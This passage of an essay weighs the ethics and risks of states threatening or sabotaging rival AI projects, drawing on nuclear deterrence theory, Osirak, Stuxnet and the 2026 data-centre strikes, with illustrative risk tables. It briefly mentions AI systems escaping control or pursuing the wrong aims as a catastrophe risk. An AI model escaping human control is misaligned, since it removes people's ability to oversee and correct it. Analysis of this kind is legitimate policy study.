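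He also argues that a rational and decent leader cannot sincerely intend to do something she knows she will have conclusive reasons not to do. She may therefore be unable to form the intention she ought to form, and might even have a duty to corrupt herself by becoming someone who cares more about revenge than about sparing the innocent. Alternatively, she could hand the decision to a vengeful subordinate or an automatic machine.

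Michael Walzer thought nuclear deterrence immoral but excused it as a response to a supreme emergency, as Hendrickson recounts in *In Defense of Realism*. Walzer wrote that "we threaten evil in order not to do it". McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, finds this absurd if it means that deterrence keeps a country from using its own nuclear weapons, because a country that gave them up could not use them. B likewise can't plausibly say that it prepares sabotage to avoid committing it, only that the preparations may prevent a recursion.

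But McMahan, who opposed nuclear deterrence, thinks the objection about intentions doesn't identify what is wrong with deterrence. He imagines two countries, Sinceria and Incertia, that face the same hostile nuclear power. Sinceria's leaders firmly intend to retaliate if attacked. Incertia's leaders have moral scruples about such an intention, so they deliberately leave the decision open. The enemy senses their doubts and is therefore more likely to attack Incertia, whose leaders might well fire in the panic that follows. Overall, Incertia is more likely than Sinceria to use its weapons, yet the objection applies only to Sinceria.

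McMahan then imagines a president who alone can release the weapons and would never do so. The president's officers sincerely intend to obey an order that will never come. McMahan thinks that if the bluff protects millions and cannot lead to a launch, the president has a duty to bluff, whatever the officers intend. He concludes that when deterrence is wrong, it is wrong because it risks the weapons being used. His main concern is for the people who would die if deterrence failed.

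This is the postman's objection to the shotgun, and it is the better one. It also allows for degree, since a small risk is easier to justify than a large one. In *Devil's Bargains*, the philosopher David Lewis, who agrees with most of Kavka's argument, likewise points out that forming a deterrent intention might be too risky. So the nurse's complaint against B depends mainly on how likely the threat is to lead to war, and much less on what B's leaders privately intend.

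### The risk in a threat that has not been carried out

The American economist Thomas Schelling thought that some threats work because they are dangerous. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he imagines two people in a rowing boat. One threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, but the other does not believe him. The threat becomes much more persuasive if he starts rocking the boat, but only because the boat might tip over. Schelling calls this a threat that leaves something to chance.

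He defines *brinkmanship* as deliberately creating a recognisable risk of war that one does not completely control. He also suggests that exposing an enemy to a 1 percent risk of disaster every week is somewhat like inflicting 1 percent of the disaster's damage each week. If the enemy held out for a year, the chance of disaster would reach about 41 percent.

In one of Schelling's examples, a European country wants Soviet troops out of Hungary, so it sends a missile over the Soviet Union every day with a nuclear warhead that may or may not go off. He writes that the country is risking all-out war for itself, Russia and "the rest of the world". That includes people with no part in the dispute, such as a nurse in Kenya.

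B's threat to sabotage a recursion is much milder than that, but its danger can be estimated in a similar way. The yearly risk of war is the product of three probabilities: the chance that A crosses B's line or B wrongly thinks it has, the chance that B then carries out its threat, and the chance that the sabotage leads to war. With invented values of 10 percent, 50 percent and 10 percent, the risk is 0.5 percent a year. If the odds stay the same, the risk over ten years is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9 percent.

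A firmer threat should make A less likely to cross the line, but it will not prevent false alarms. Suppose the 10 percent is made up of a 6 percent chance that A starts a recursion and a 4 percent chance that B wrongly thinks it has. The table keeps the chance that sabotage leads to war at 10 percent.

| | A starts a recursion | False alarm | B carries out the threat | Yearly risk of war | Risk over ten years |
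|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A does not believe the threat | 6 percent | 4 percent | 50 percent | 0.5 percent | 4.9 percent |
| A mostly believes it | 1 percent | 4 percent | 90 percent | 0.45 percent | 4.4 percent |
| A never starts a recursion | 0 percent | 4 percent | 90 percent | 0.36 percent | 3.5 percent |

The threat in the last row deters A perfectly but still exposes the nurse to a 3.5 percent chance of war. Making the threat firmer removes most of the recursions but also makes B more likely to act on its mistakes. A can avoid deliberately provoking B but can't stop B from misreading a satellite image, and the nurse can't prevent either.

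She may still be better off with the threat than without it. In the middle row, the threat cuts the chance of a recursion by five percentage points a year and creates a 0.45 percent chance of war. If we count only the recursions it deters, the threat lowers her total risk when a recursion has more than about a 9 percent chance of ending in something as bad for her as the war. Whether people think the threat is worth its risk will therefore depend on their estimate of that chance.

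The risk also depends on how long the arrangement lasts. In 1983 the US Catholic bishops accepted nuclear deterrence on strict conditions, as a "transitional strategy" on the way to disarmament, in words Sagan quotes in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*. By 2017, the transition had lasted 34 years. That year Pope Francis condemned even the possession of nuclear weapons, partly because they might go off by accident, according to Plough's *The Problem with Nuclear Deterrence*. Hendrycks and Khoja also mean the reliance on sabotage to be temporary. A risk of 0.5 percent a year would add up to about 2.5 percent over five years and nearly 16 percent over 34.

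### Sabotage beforehand instead of retaliation afterwards

Much of Kavka's puzzle disappears because sabotage under MAIM would come before an attack rather than after one. In *The Logic of Deterrence*, the philosopher Anthony Kenny asks whether any threat strong enough to deter a nuclear aggressor must be immoral to carry out. B's threat need not be immoral to carry out, because corrupting a training run kills nobody by itself. If B would be justified in corrupting the run, B may generally threaten to do so.

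B's leaders could also intend the sabotage without corrupting themselves. Nuclear retaliation comes too late to save the victims of the first strike, but sabotage can still prevent what B fears. A decent leader might therefore have good reasons to carry out the sabotage.

For the same reason, however, B is more likely to carry out its threat, which raises the second probability in the calculation. A president whose cities are already in ruins may see no point in destroying someone else's, but B's leaders will have reason to sabotage until the recursion is finished, and their reasons will get stronger as it nears the end.

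Harming A is also harder to justify before A has acted. Claire Finkelstein's *Threats and Preemptive Practices* distinguishes cases in which people may harm a wrongdoer before he acts from cases in which they may only threaten him. You may kill someone you reasonably fear is about to kill you. But a military commander may sometimes threaten disproportionate retaliation that he would not ordinarily be allowed to carry out. So even if B may threaten A, B might not be allowed to break A's computers. Under MAIM, B needs permission to use force as well, because it expects to do so if the warning fails.

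In *Justification of Deterrent Violence*, Farrell defends some deterrent violence by comparing it to self-defence. His principle is that a wrongdoer who knowingly forces someone else to choose between harming him and being harmed should bear the harm, which seems fair if the choice really is forced. This would support B if A had wrongfully left it no other way to survive. But under nuclear deterrence, the attacker has made his intentions clear before anyone retaliates, whereas B has to decide while A's project is unfinished. B may therefore punish A for a choice that A has not forced on it.

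MAIM can also begin to do harm while its supporters still describe it as a threat. Schelling distinguishes threats meant to keep an opponent from starting something from threats meant to make him stop. If you park your car across a road, the other driver decides whether there will be a crash. If he is parked there and you want him to move, you have to start driving at him. Threats of the second kind often consist of punishment that continues until the opponent gives in. Telling A not to start a recursion is like parking across the road. Once A has started, B's gradually harsher attacks are more like driving at A, because each one does damage and adds to the risk.

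Even preparing for sabotage may be dangerous. To have a convincing cyberattack ready, B might need to break into A's data centre months in advance and leave hidden code there, whereas the landowner keeps his shotgun on his own land. If A's engineers find the code, they may not be able to tell whether B is spying, preparing for an emergency or about to attack.

### Whether MAIM would be stable

All of this assumes that the threat works reasonably well. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that it does, because they think MAIM lacks most of what makes nuclear deterrence stable. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and its victim can see it coming, tell who launched it, and probably retaliate with devastating effect. Nuclear weapons also don't launch themselves, and every nuclear power understands the situation. By contrast, AI research advances in small steps, some of them in secret. An attack on a project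 may fail or be hard to trace, and the AI system may itself escape control.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong standard, since MAIM does not rely on retaliation. They add that nuclear deterrence has survived even though its supposed requirements have often been under strain. That is fair, since a threat can be useful without being as reliable as a nuclear arsenal. But some of the missing features matter even for threats that do not involve retaliation.

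One of these is a clear line, but a rival could approach a recursion in steps so small that no single one seemed to justify a response. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that ambiguity can deter too, and that much of the law works well with vague words such as "reasonable". Continuing talks would make the line clearer, and if those failed, a mild early attack would show A that it had gone too far. The comparison with law is weaker than it looks, because a driver accused of unreasonable speed can go to court, whereas under MAIM the accuser decides what is reasonable and carries out the punishment. Vagueness may frighten A into being careful, but it also makes A and B more likely to disagree about whether A has crossed the line.

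Hendrycks and Khoja cite American hints of nuclear retaliation against a cyberattack as evidence that vague threats work. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review to make nearly the opposite point, that China may be too frightened to sabotage an American project if it believes a damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. A more effective American threat therefore weakens China's, but MAIM needs both countries to feel vulnerable.

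On attribution, Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can deter A even if A never learns who did it. But they don't address the possibility that A will blame the wrong country. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to be able to imitate another state's coding style and methods. If B sabotages A's project and A blames Russia, Russians will bear part of the risk of B's policy, though their government had no part in the sabotage.

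The shortage of time is harder to assess. David Abecassis, writing for MIRI, fears that a recursion could finish before anyone noticed it and responded, while Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take months or years. Nobody has run one, so the disagreement probably won't be settled in time to be useful. Even months may give B less time than it seems, because B would first have to discover the recursion, convince itself that the evidence was good, try a mild attack, and wait to see whether A backed down.

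Abecassis also argues that the plan for inspections is circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to make their rivals open their data centres, but until they have inspectors inside, they can't reliably tell when to carry out the threat. He would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Outsiders can count factories and data centres far more easily than they can detect a recursion, so there should be fewer false alarms. But B would then be threatening projects that are further from doing any harm, and people would wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI.

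Morally, his most serious worry is that sabotage may only delay a determined rival. B might then threaten targets unrelated to AI to pressure A into stopping the project. Deterrence theorists call this a shift from *denial*, which makes the unwanted act likely to fail, to *punishment*, which imposes harm in response even if the act succeeds. Unlike a threat to corrupt a training run, which targets the danger itself, a threat to shut down A's power grid targets hospitals and homes. This raises Kavka's puzzle again, because B would be threatening innocent people with harm it might have no right to inflict.

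Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect better security to push states towards more violent threats as well. A well-funded project might use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix the flaws that hackers exploit. If it also kept out spies and saboteurs, a rival could threaten it only with missiles. One government might then fire at a building where it wrongly believed another was training its most advanced system. It might make that mistake because the other had begun hiding its research.

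MAIM's supporters see this danger and want states to avoid hardening their projects so much that rivals take it as a drastic escalation. One defender, replying to Wildeford and Delaney's article, says that states should work to keep their AI projects vulnerable to one another even as the technology changes. This would preserve the milder options, but it would also require governments to leave their most valuable computers open to attack, and criminals and terrorists might attack them too. Few governments seem likely to agree to that for long.

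Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could slow a race for a while and leave more time for safety research, though better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers manage without huge data centres. They also point out that an unrestrained race could lead to nuclear war, and say they cannot tell whether deterrence or such a race is more dangerous. This position is reasonable, but it leaves B without the evidence to tell the nurse that its threat had made her safer.

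### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller propose an alternative that does not depend on stopping anyone. Under their AGI Rideout strategy, published in April 2026, the United States would make its AI industry and infrastructure able to withstand disruption and develop ways to counter the new weapons that AI might give its adversaries. The strategy is meant to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI, however fast it comes, and to leave future leaders with as many choices as possible. They say it is not intended to win the race to AGI or to slow it down.

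During the Cold War, some changes in strategy made the nuclear rivalry more stable. Missile submarines are the standard example, because a country whose submarines could survive a surprise attack had less reason to launch all its nuclear weapons in response to a doubtful warning. Similarly, a government that expected to survive a rival's breakthrough in AI would have less reason to treat each alarming report as its last chance to act.

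Mueller's chapter for Perry World House and RAND describes three ways to avert attacks on AGI projects. A state can protect its projects so that attacks are likely to fail, threaten to punish an attacker, or give its rivals less reason to attack, for example by being open about its work or sharing the technology. Threatening punishment works poorly against sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. Mueller also stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. A state might therefore attack to prevent a disarming strike that its rival could not have carried out.

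Protection and sharing impose much less on other people than a threat of sabotage does. A threat of sabotage could start a war if someone misreads a satellite image. If the United States instead keeps spare data centres and backs up its models, it endangers nobody in Kenya, and if it shares a malaria drug, it helps people there.

Resilience can still make a rival nervous. If only the leading state protects its projects, a weaker state may fear losing its last means of holding the leader back. Hendrycks and Khoja would expect a heavily protected race to cause panic, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's warning about missiles also applies here. The strategy would be safer if the United States combined its defences with some openness and did not object when China protected its own data centres in the same way.

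The strategy's larger problem is that it leaves every project running. That may be acceptable to someone who mainly fears a rival's dominance, since better defences directly counter new weapons. It offers much less to someone who fears an uncontrolled superintelligence, because nobody can recover from human extinction. To prevent that, states would have to slow down together or stop the project some other way. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games in which the two sides tend to sabotage each other, even though both would grow faster by cooperating. When the model includes dangers that build up and threaten both sides, such as AI systems that pursue the wrong aims, an agreement to limit the spread of the technology becomes possible.

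## How likely an attack is to work, and to start a war

Anyone who wants to stop an AI project by force has to forecast whether the attack will remove much of the danger and whether it will start a war. Nobody has yet attacked a project close to superintelligence, so the nearest evidence comes from studies of why states attack early, from raids on nuclear programmes and, since March 2026, from drone strikes on data centres.

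### When leaders are tempted to attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked whether the approach of AGI could lead states to go to war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. They built a framework of four variables and considered three scenarios. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the variables in the newsletter *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), from a version titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

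The risk of war depends partly on the shift in power that leaders expect. If AI spreads slowly through a country's industries and armed forces, its rivals have time to catch up and little reason to panic. An intelligence recursion that finished in months would leave them only that long to act.

Another variable is how well an attack would work. A rival that trains its models in two or three enormous data centres is a tempting target, so Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened sites with spare capacity. The consequences for the attacker also matter, from lost trade to nuclear retaliation. The last variable is whether leaders expect to clash with the rival anyway, either because they foresee a war or because they think the rival would make intolerable demands once it was stronger. A Chinese leader who thinks a war over Taiwan is coming has less to lose by attacking early than one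 who expects to keep trading with a more powerful America.

On this account, leaders are most likely to attack when they expect AGI to quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect whoever builds it first to stay ahead. Burdette and Demelash still think war is unlikely in absolute terms, because leaders would have to believe all this about a technology that nobody has seen. They would also have to believe that they could use force without setting off a general war, which might itself destroy them.

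They find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. That makes sense, because a country that already has AGI knows what it is worth and faces a weaker opponent, whereas a country trying to prevent the first AGI has to attack a stronger rival based on a forecast. But it is bad news for anyone who hopes that force will mostly be used in self-defence, because B, which has no project and only wants to be safe, is then less likely to attack than a state that has won the race and wants to stay ahead. The nurse in Kenya would be bearing a risk of war so that another country could keep its lead.

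The low estimate is a judgement about politics, since there are no past AGI races to base it on, and it could change if leaders' beliefs changed. Clark warns that if people who work on AI policy convince governments that AI will transform the world, they may also convince them that a rival's project is worth bombing. Karl Mueller, in the Perry World House and RAND volume, advises the country in the lead not to oversell the military potential of AGI. He concedes that the US government has little influence on this compared with companies that oversell it to attract investors.

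James Fearon, writing in the same volume, argues that even a state with AGI could not safely invade a properly armed nuclear power or coerce it on anything vital. A perfect missile shield would not stop bombs smuggled in or released from undersea vehicles near a port. If governments accept this, they have a much smaller shift in power to fear and are much less tempted to attack. His argument would still not reassure a government that fears losing control of the technology altogether.

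### What raids on nuclear programmes achieved

In June 1981 Israeli jets wrecked the Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it had begun operating. Iraq was already fighting Iran and did not hit back, and France never replaced the reactor. The raid was a complete success if judged only by what happened to the reactor.

By contrast, *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, draws on interviews with Iraqi scientists and finds that the raid triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Until 1981 Iraq had been moving gradually towards being able to build a bomb, without firmly deciding to build one, and the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons while French technicians and international inspectors were watching. After the raid, Saddam Hussein put far more money and staff into enriching uranium at sites that foreigners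 did not know about. When the Gulf War interrupted the programme a decade later, Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a bomb.

Historians still dispute how much of this the raid caused. Hal Brands and David Palkki studied Iraqi records that American forces captured in 2003, and found that Saddam was already talking in the late 1970s about what a bomb would let Iraq do to Israel. He might have ordered a weapons programme anyway, and with Osirak running he would have had a second route to a bomb. The raid probably closed one route and sped up Iraq's work on the other, so it is hard to say even in hindsight how much it delayed an Iraqi bomb.

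Israel's 2007 attack on a reactor in eastern Syria went better. Syria denied that there had been a reactor, did not retaliate and never rebuilt it. Israel stayed silent about the raid for over ten years, which made it easier for Syria's government to do nothing.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, examines every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or considered doing so. States were more likely to do either when they had fought the target before, when the target was highly autocratic, and when the two countries' foreign policies diverged. China and the United States fought each other in Korea, and at least one of the other two conditions would also hold, whichever of them was considering an attack.

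Most of the attacks in that period came during wars that had already begun, so they are weak evidence of whether a raid would start one. The targets also had no nuclear weapons. Governments that considered attacking a larger power mostly decided against it. American officials debated destroying China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964 and sounded out the Soviet Union about helping, but the United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. In 1969 the Soviet Union hinted that it might bomb the Chinese sites itself, but it did not. A government that looks only at the successful raids is therefore looking at cases in which the attacker had already judged the risk to be small.

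Stuxnet, the best-known case of computer sabotage, is closer to what MAIM's supporters have in mind. The program, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, reached the control systems of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz around 2009. It changed the speed of the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, while showing operators normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of the nearly 9,000 centrifuges it had installed.

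American officials told the journalist David Sanger that the Stuxnet sabotage had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka disputed this in a 2013 RUSI Journal article because Iran's uranium enrichment capacity grew during the period when Stuxnet was supposed to be crippling it. Stuxnet could still have delayed the programme if capacity would otherwise have grown faster, but we can't observe what would have happened without the attack. Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet, but it did build up its own hackers, whom American officials later blamed for attacks on American banks and the Saudi state oil company. Stuxnet also spread to computers worldwide that had nothing to do with enrichment, although it did little damage there.

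The largest attacks came in June 2025. Israel spent twelve days bombing Iran's nuclear and military sites and killing its nuclear scientists, and the United States joined in with 14 of its heaviest conventional bombs. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, killing around 30 people, and then a few at an American base in Qatar after giving warning. The attacks killed more than a thousand people in Iran, by its government's count. Iran also suspended cooperation with international inspectors. They lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched most of the way to weapons grade, which left outsiders knowing less than before the attacks about how close Iran was to a bomb.

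Within nine months of the 2025 strikes, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again. The delay caused by the first strikes can't be measured, because the second war began before anyone could see how quickly Iran would have rebuilt. It is too early to estimate the delay from the 2026 war, since in October Iran was still announcing what it would hit if the fighting resumed. In July 2025, the strikes seemed not to have started a wider war. By the following March that was less clear, though the causes of the second war are also disputed.

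A delay of a year or two would matter more in AI than in nuclear physics, because AI changes so fast, but it might be harder to achieve. Iraq had one large reactor and could not replace it, whereas American companies have many data centres and can move work between them. An engineer can also copy a finished model onto a rack of drives, so the lasting damage would be to the chips.

### The data centres hit in 2026

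Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March and damaged another in Bahrain. Connor Martin reports in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* that the strikes damaged the buildings, cut their power and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage. In September Amazon concluded that it could not restore data that customers had stored only at two of the sites. Most customers had copies elsewhere or could still reach their data, and had resumed work in other regions.

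American and Israeli forces bombed data centres in Tehran in the same war. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centres and the undersea cables that serve them would be targets if the fighting resumed. The Emirates are now reportedly reviewing their plans for Stargate UAE, an AI campus that Iran had threatened by name and that was originally meant to cover ten square miles. The threat may hold back more AI computing than the drones destroyed, even though Iran was trying to hurt its enemies, not to slow anyone's research.

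Ukraine's campaign came closer to an attack on AI. Its drones hit three of the internet company Yandex's six Russian data centres within four days. According to *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026), the first attack, on the night of 7 October, started a fire at Sasovo and shut down a site that reportedly houses two of Yandex's three AI supercomputers. A second attack damaged part of a data centre in Kaluga on 9 October, and a third shut down one in Vladimir that weekend.

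*Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that connectivity on Yandex's network fell to about 70 percent of normal after the first strike. The company moved work to its other sites, two of which were hit within days. Russians had trouble sending email, making payments and finding their way around cities. RFE/RL's *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business* adds that the disruption reached other countries where Yandex operates and that repairs would reportedly take months. Few of the people affected had any connection with the war effort or with AI.

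The strikes reported in Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) do seem to have set back AI within Russia. The supercomputers run on Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia cannot easily replace because of sanctions. But the Council on Foreign Relations expects almost no effect on the worldwide AI race, since a Kremlin-aligned university estimates that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China.

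Ukraine hit the Yandex data centre in retaliation for Russian strikes on its own data centres. A few days later it hit another Russian data centre, which the country's largest bank was still building. Since each side was already attacking the other's data centres, it is hard to tell whether any later Russian attack was a response to the Yandex strike.

Neither campaign was meant to stop a frontier AI project. Yandex does train AI models, though, and supporters of MAIM could point out that three of its data centres burned or went offline without a nuclear response from Russia. That is some evidence that such strikes need not lead to nuclear war. But Russia and Ukraine had already been fighting a full-scale war for more than four years, so the strikes did not start one, and Russia had little reason to think that Yandex was about to decide the balance of power. Nobody has yet struck a leading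 laboratory on which a nuclear power had staked its future. If Chinese missiles hit OpenAI's largest data centre in peacetime, an American president would face pressures that the Yandex strikes did not create in Moscow.

The strikes do at least show that a country with a modest budget can put a data centre out of action with drones. Prospective attackers can be more confident of hitting the building than of achieving what they want by hitting it.

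### How an attack might grow into a war

Mueller takes some comfort from the record of deterrence. He argues that wars do not start by accident, because a leader has to decide that fighting is a good idea. Leaders rarely decide to fight another great power, since the harm would be so obvious. Limited attacks that look low-risk or deniable are harder to deter, and he warns that something short of war can grow into a small war and then a big one. He also notes that a state losing the race might gladly accept retaliation in kind, because its rival would lose more. To deter such a state, its rival would have to threaten something worse than an attack on its data centres, and that threat would itself be a step towards a larger war.

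Fearon suggests that if each side suspects the other has hacked its military systems, neither can be sure that a complicated operation will go to plan, and both may hesitate to start one. This would restrain a missile campaign more than covert sabotage, because an attacker loses little if sabotage fails.

Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China will come to fear an American monopoly on superintelligence. If it does, he sees a 60 percent chance that China will mount attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he sees a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25 percent chance that the threat or use of sabotage holds the United States back. They also imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down.

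Instead of going to war, the United States might refuse to stop and move its training underground. But AI computing is closely tied to the American economy and armed forces, so Delaney warns that an attack might look more hostile than China intended. He also thinks an attack on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. In that case the attack might make the war worse, but it would not have started it.

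In general, the methods most likely to cause a long delay are also the most likely to start a war. Delaney's list begins with cyberattacks, followed by hiring criminals to cut cables, assassinating researchers, missile strikes, and finally a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across the continent. The nuclear explosion might set American AI back by years, but it would also shut down hospitals and water pumps, and a president would be unlikely to treat it as a message about AI policy.

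### The expected deaths on each side

A simple test brings the two forecasts together. An attack lowers the expected number of deaths only if

r × p × L > w × D + B

The left side is the expected number of deaths the attack would prevent, and the right side is the expected number it would cause. The values here are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the project causes a catastrophe | 10 percent |
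| r | Share of that chance which the attack removes | 20 percent |
| L | Deaths in the catastrophe | 8 billion |
| w | Chance that the attack starts a major war | 5 percent |
| D | Deaths in that war | 1 billion |
| B | Lives lost because benefits arrive later | 5 million |

The left side is 0.2 × 0.1 × 8 billion, or 160 million. The right side is 50 million from the war plus 5 million from delay, or 55 million. The attack therefore passes on these figures. With everything else fixed, it would pass as long as the chance of catastrophe were above about 3.4 percent.

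The 5 percent chance of war would fit Delaney's odds if one in eight American refusals to back down led to a major war, but he does not estimate that fraction. If the chance of war were 16 percent, the calculation would come out against the attack. B is the easiest figure to dispute. Five million is about a month's deaths worldwide, and someone who expects AI to end most disease within a few years would choose a much higher number for B.

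The calculation also assumes that the project is what B thinks it is. Suppose B's intelligence service is right only 30 percent of the time when it reports a project this dangerous, and that the other projects are harmless. The expected benefit falls to 48 million, but the risk of war does not fall, because a rival whose harmless data centre was destroyed would be at least as angry as one whose project was dangerous. The attack now fails the test by 7 million lives. It would pass again if the service were right 35 percent of the time. CNAS recommends that Washington develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the abilities of leading models. This would help make such reports more accurate, which would be as useful to a government trying to avoid a mistaken attack as to one that wanted to carry out an attack.

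The effect on r matters even more, because destroying a project removes its danger only if nobody else creates the same danger. Suppose an attack has a 40 percent chance of stopping the target for good. Suppose also that, if the target's system would have killed everyone, each other project that continues has a 50 percent chance of building a system that does the same. Then r is 0.4 × 0.5ᵏ, where k is the number of other projects. The original figure of 20 percent corresponds to one other project.

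| Other projects that continue | r | Deaths prevented if the intelligence is right | Deaths prevented if it is right 30 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 percent | 320 million | 96 million |
| One | 20 percent | 160 million | 48 million |
| Two | 10 percent | 80 million | 24 million |
| Three | 5 percent | 40 million | 12 million |

Against a toll of 55 million, the attack passes with perfect intelligence if there are fewer than three competitors. With poor intelligence, it passes only if there are none. The table assumes that projects are independent, but real ones would not be, and an attack might frighten some of the others into stopping. The table still shows why an agreed ban matters so much to Yudkowsky's position, since a strike on the last rogue data centre does far more good than a strike on one among many. If B has its own project, that project should be counted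 in the first column.

An attack can even add to the danger, making the share removed negative. If Braut-Hegghammer is right about Osirak, the raid turned Iraq's vague interest in the bomb into a secret programme. An AI company that had been publishing safety tests might likewise respond to an attack by working in secret, rushing and dropping the tests. If an attack raises the chance of catastrophe, the case for attacking gets weaker as the danger grows, whatever the risk of war.

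A milder method can pass this test even if it removes little of the danger. Suppose Stuxnet-style sabotage removes only 5 percent of the danger but has only a 0.5 percent chance of starting a war. If B stays the same, it would prevent 40 million expected deaths and cause 10 million. With perfect intelligence, the air strike would prevent more deaths on net. But if the intelligence is right only 30 percent of the time, the air strike fails the test, while the sabotage still passes narrowly, preventing 12 million expected deaths and causing 10 million. A government that doubts its intelligence therefore has a reason to prefer sabotage.

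The size of L depends on which danger B fears. If the worst that A's success could bring is a war of conquest that kills 100 million people, the left side of the original example falls to 2 million and the air strike fails the test by a wide margin. For the attack to pass, B would have to fear extinction, or give a very large weight to loss of freedom as well as loss of life.

### What the sum leaves out

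A government could get every number right and still violate someone's rights. In the example, raising r by one percentage point prevents 8 million expected deaths. If murdering the engineers' children would raise r by that much, by frightening the rest of the staff into resigning, the total would be favourable. Almost everybody thinks the children have a right not to be killed that no such benefit can override. The people a war would kill have rights too. A favourable total is relevant only to proportionality, one of several just-war conditions.

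The table also omits retaliation in kind, because w covers only a major war. A might respond by wrecking B's data centres, including the ones that run hospitals and banks. Ukraine's strikes on Yandex were this kind of response. Retaliation can also harm third parties. The customers who lost their data in the Emirates had done nothing to Iran, and no entry in the table would have included their losses.

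An attack also sets a precedent, as Lee warned about preventive war in general. If each attack had an even chance of prompting another one just as risky, the series would average two attacks, and the expected deaths from war would double to 100 million. Later attacks might also remove some danger, which would partly offset the added deaths. But B controls only the first attack and may be the target of the second.

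Finally, B estimates the numbers itself. If B puts the chance of catastrophe at 3 percent, the left side of the original example is 48 million and the attack fails the test. At 4 percent, it is 64 million and the attack passes. No experiment can distinguish between those two estimates. Burdette and Demelash think the more likely attacker is a state defending its monopoly, which would benefit from the higher estimate. It could arrive at 4 percent without lying, by choosing which scientists to ask.
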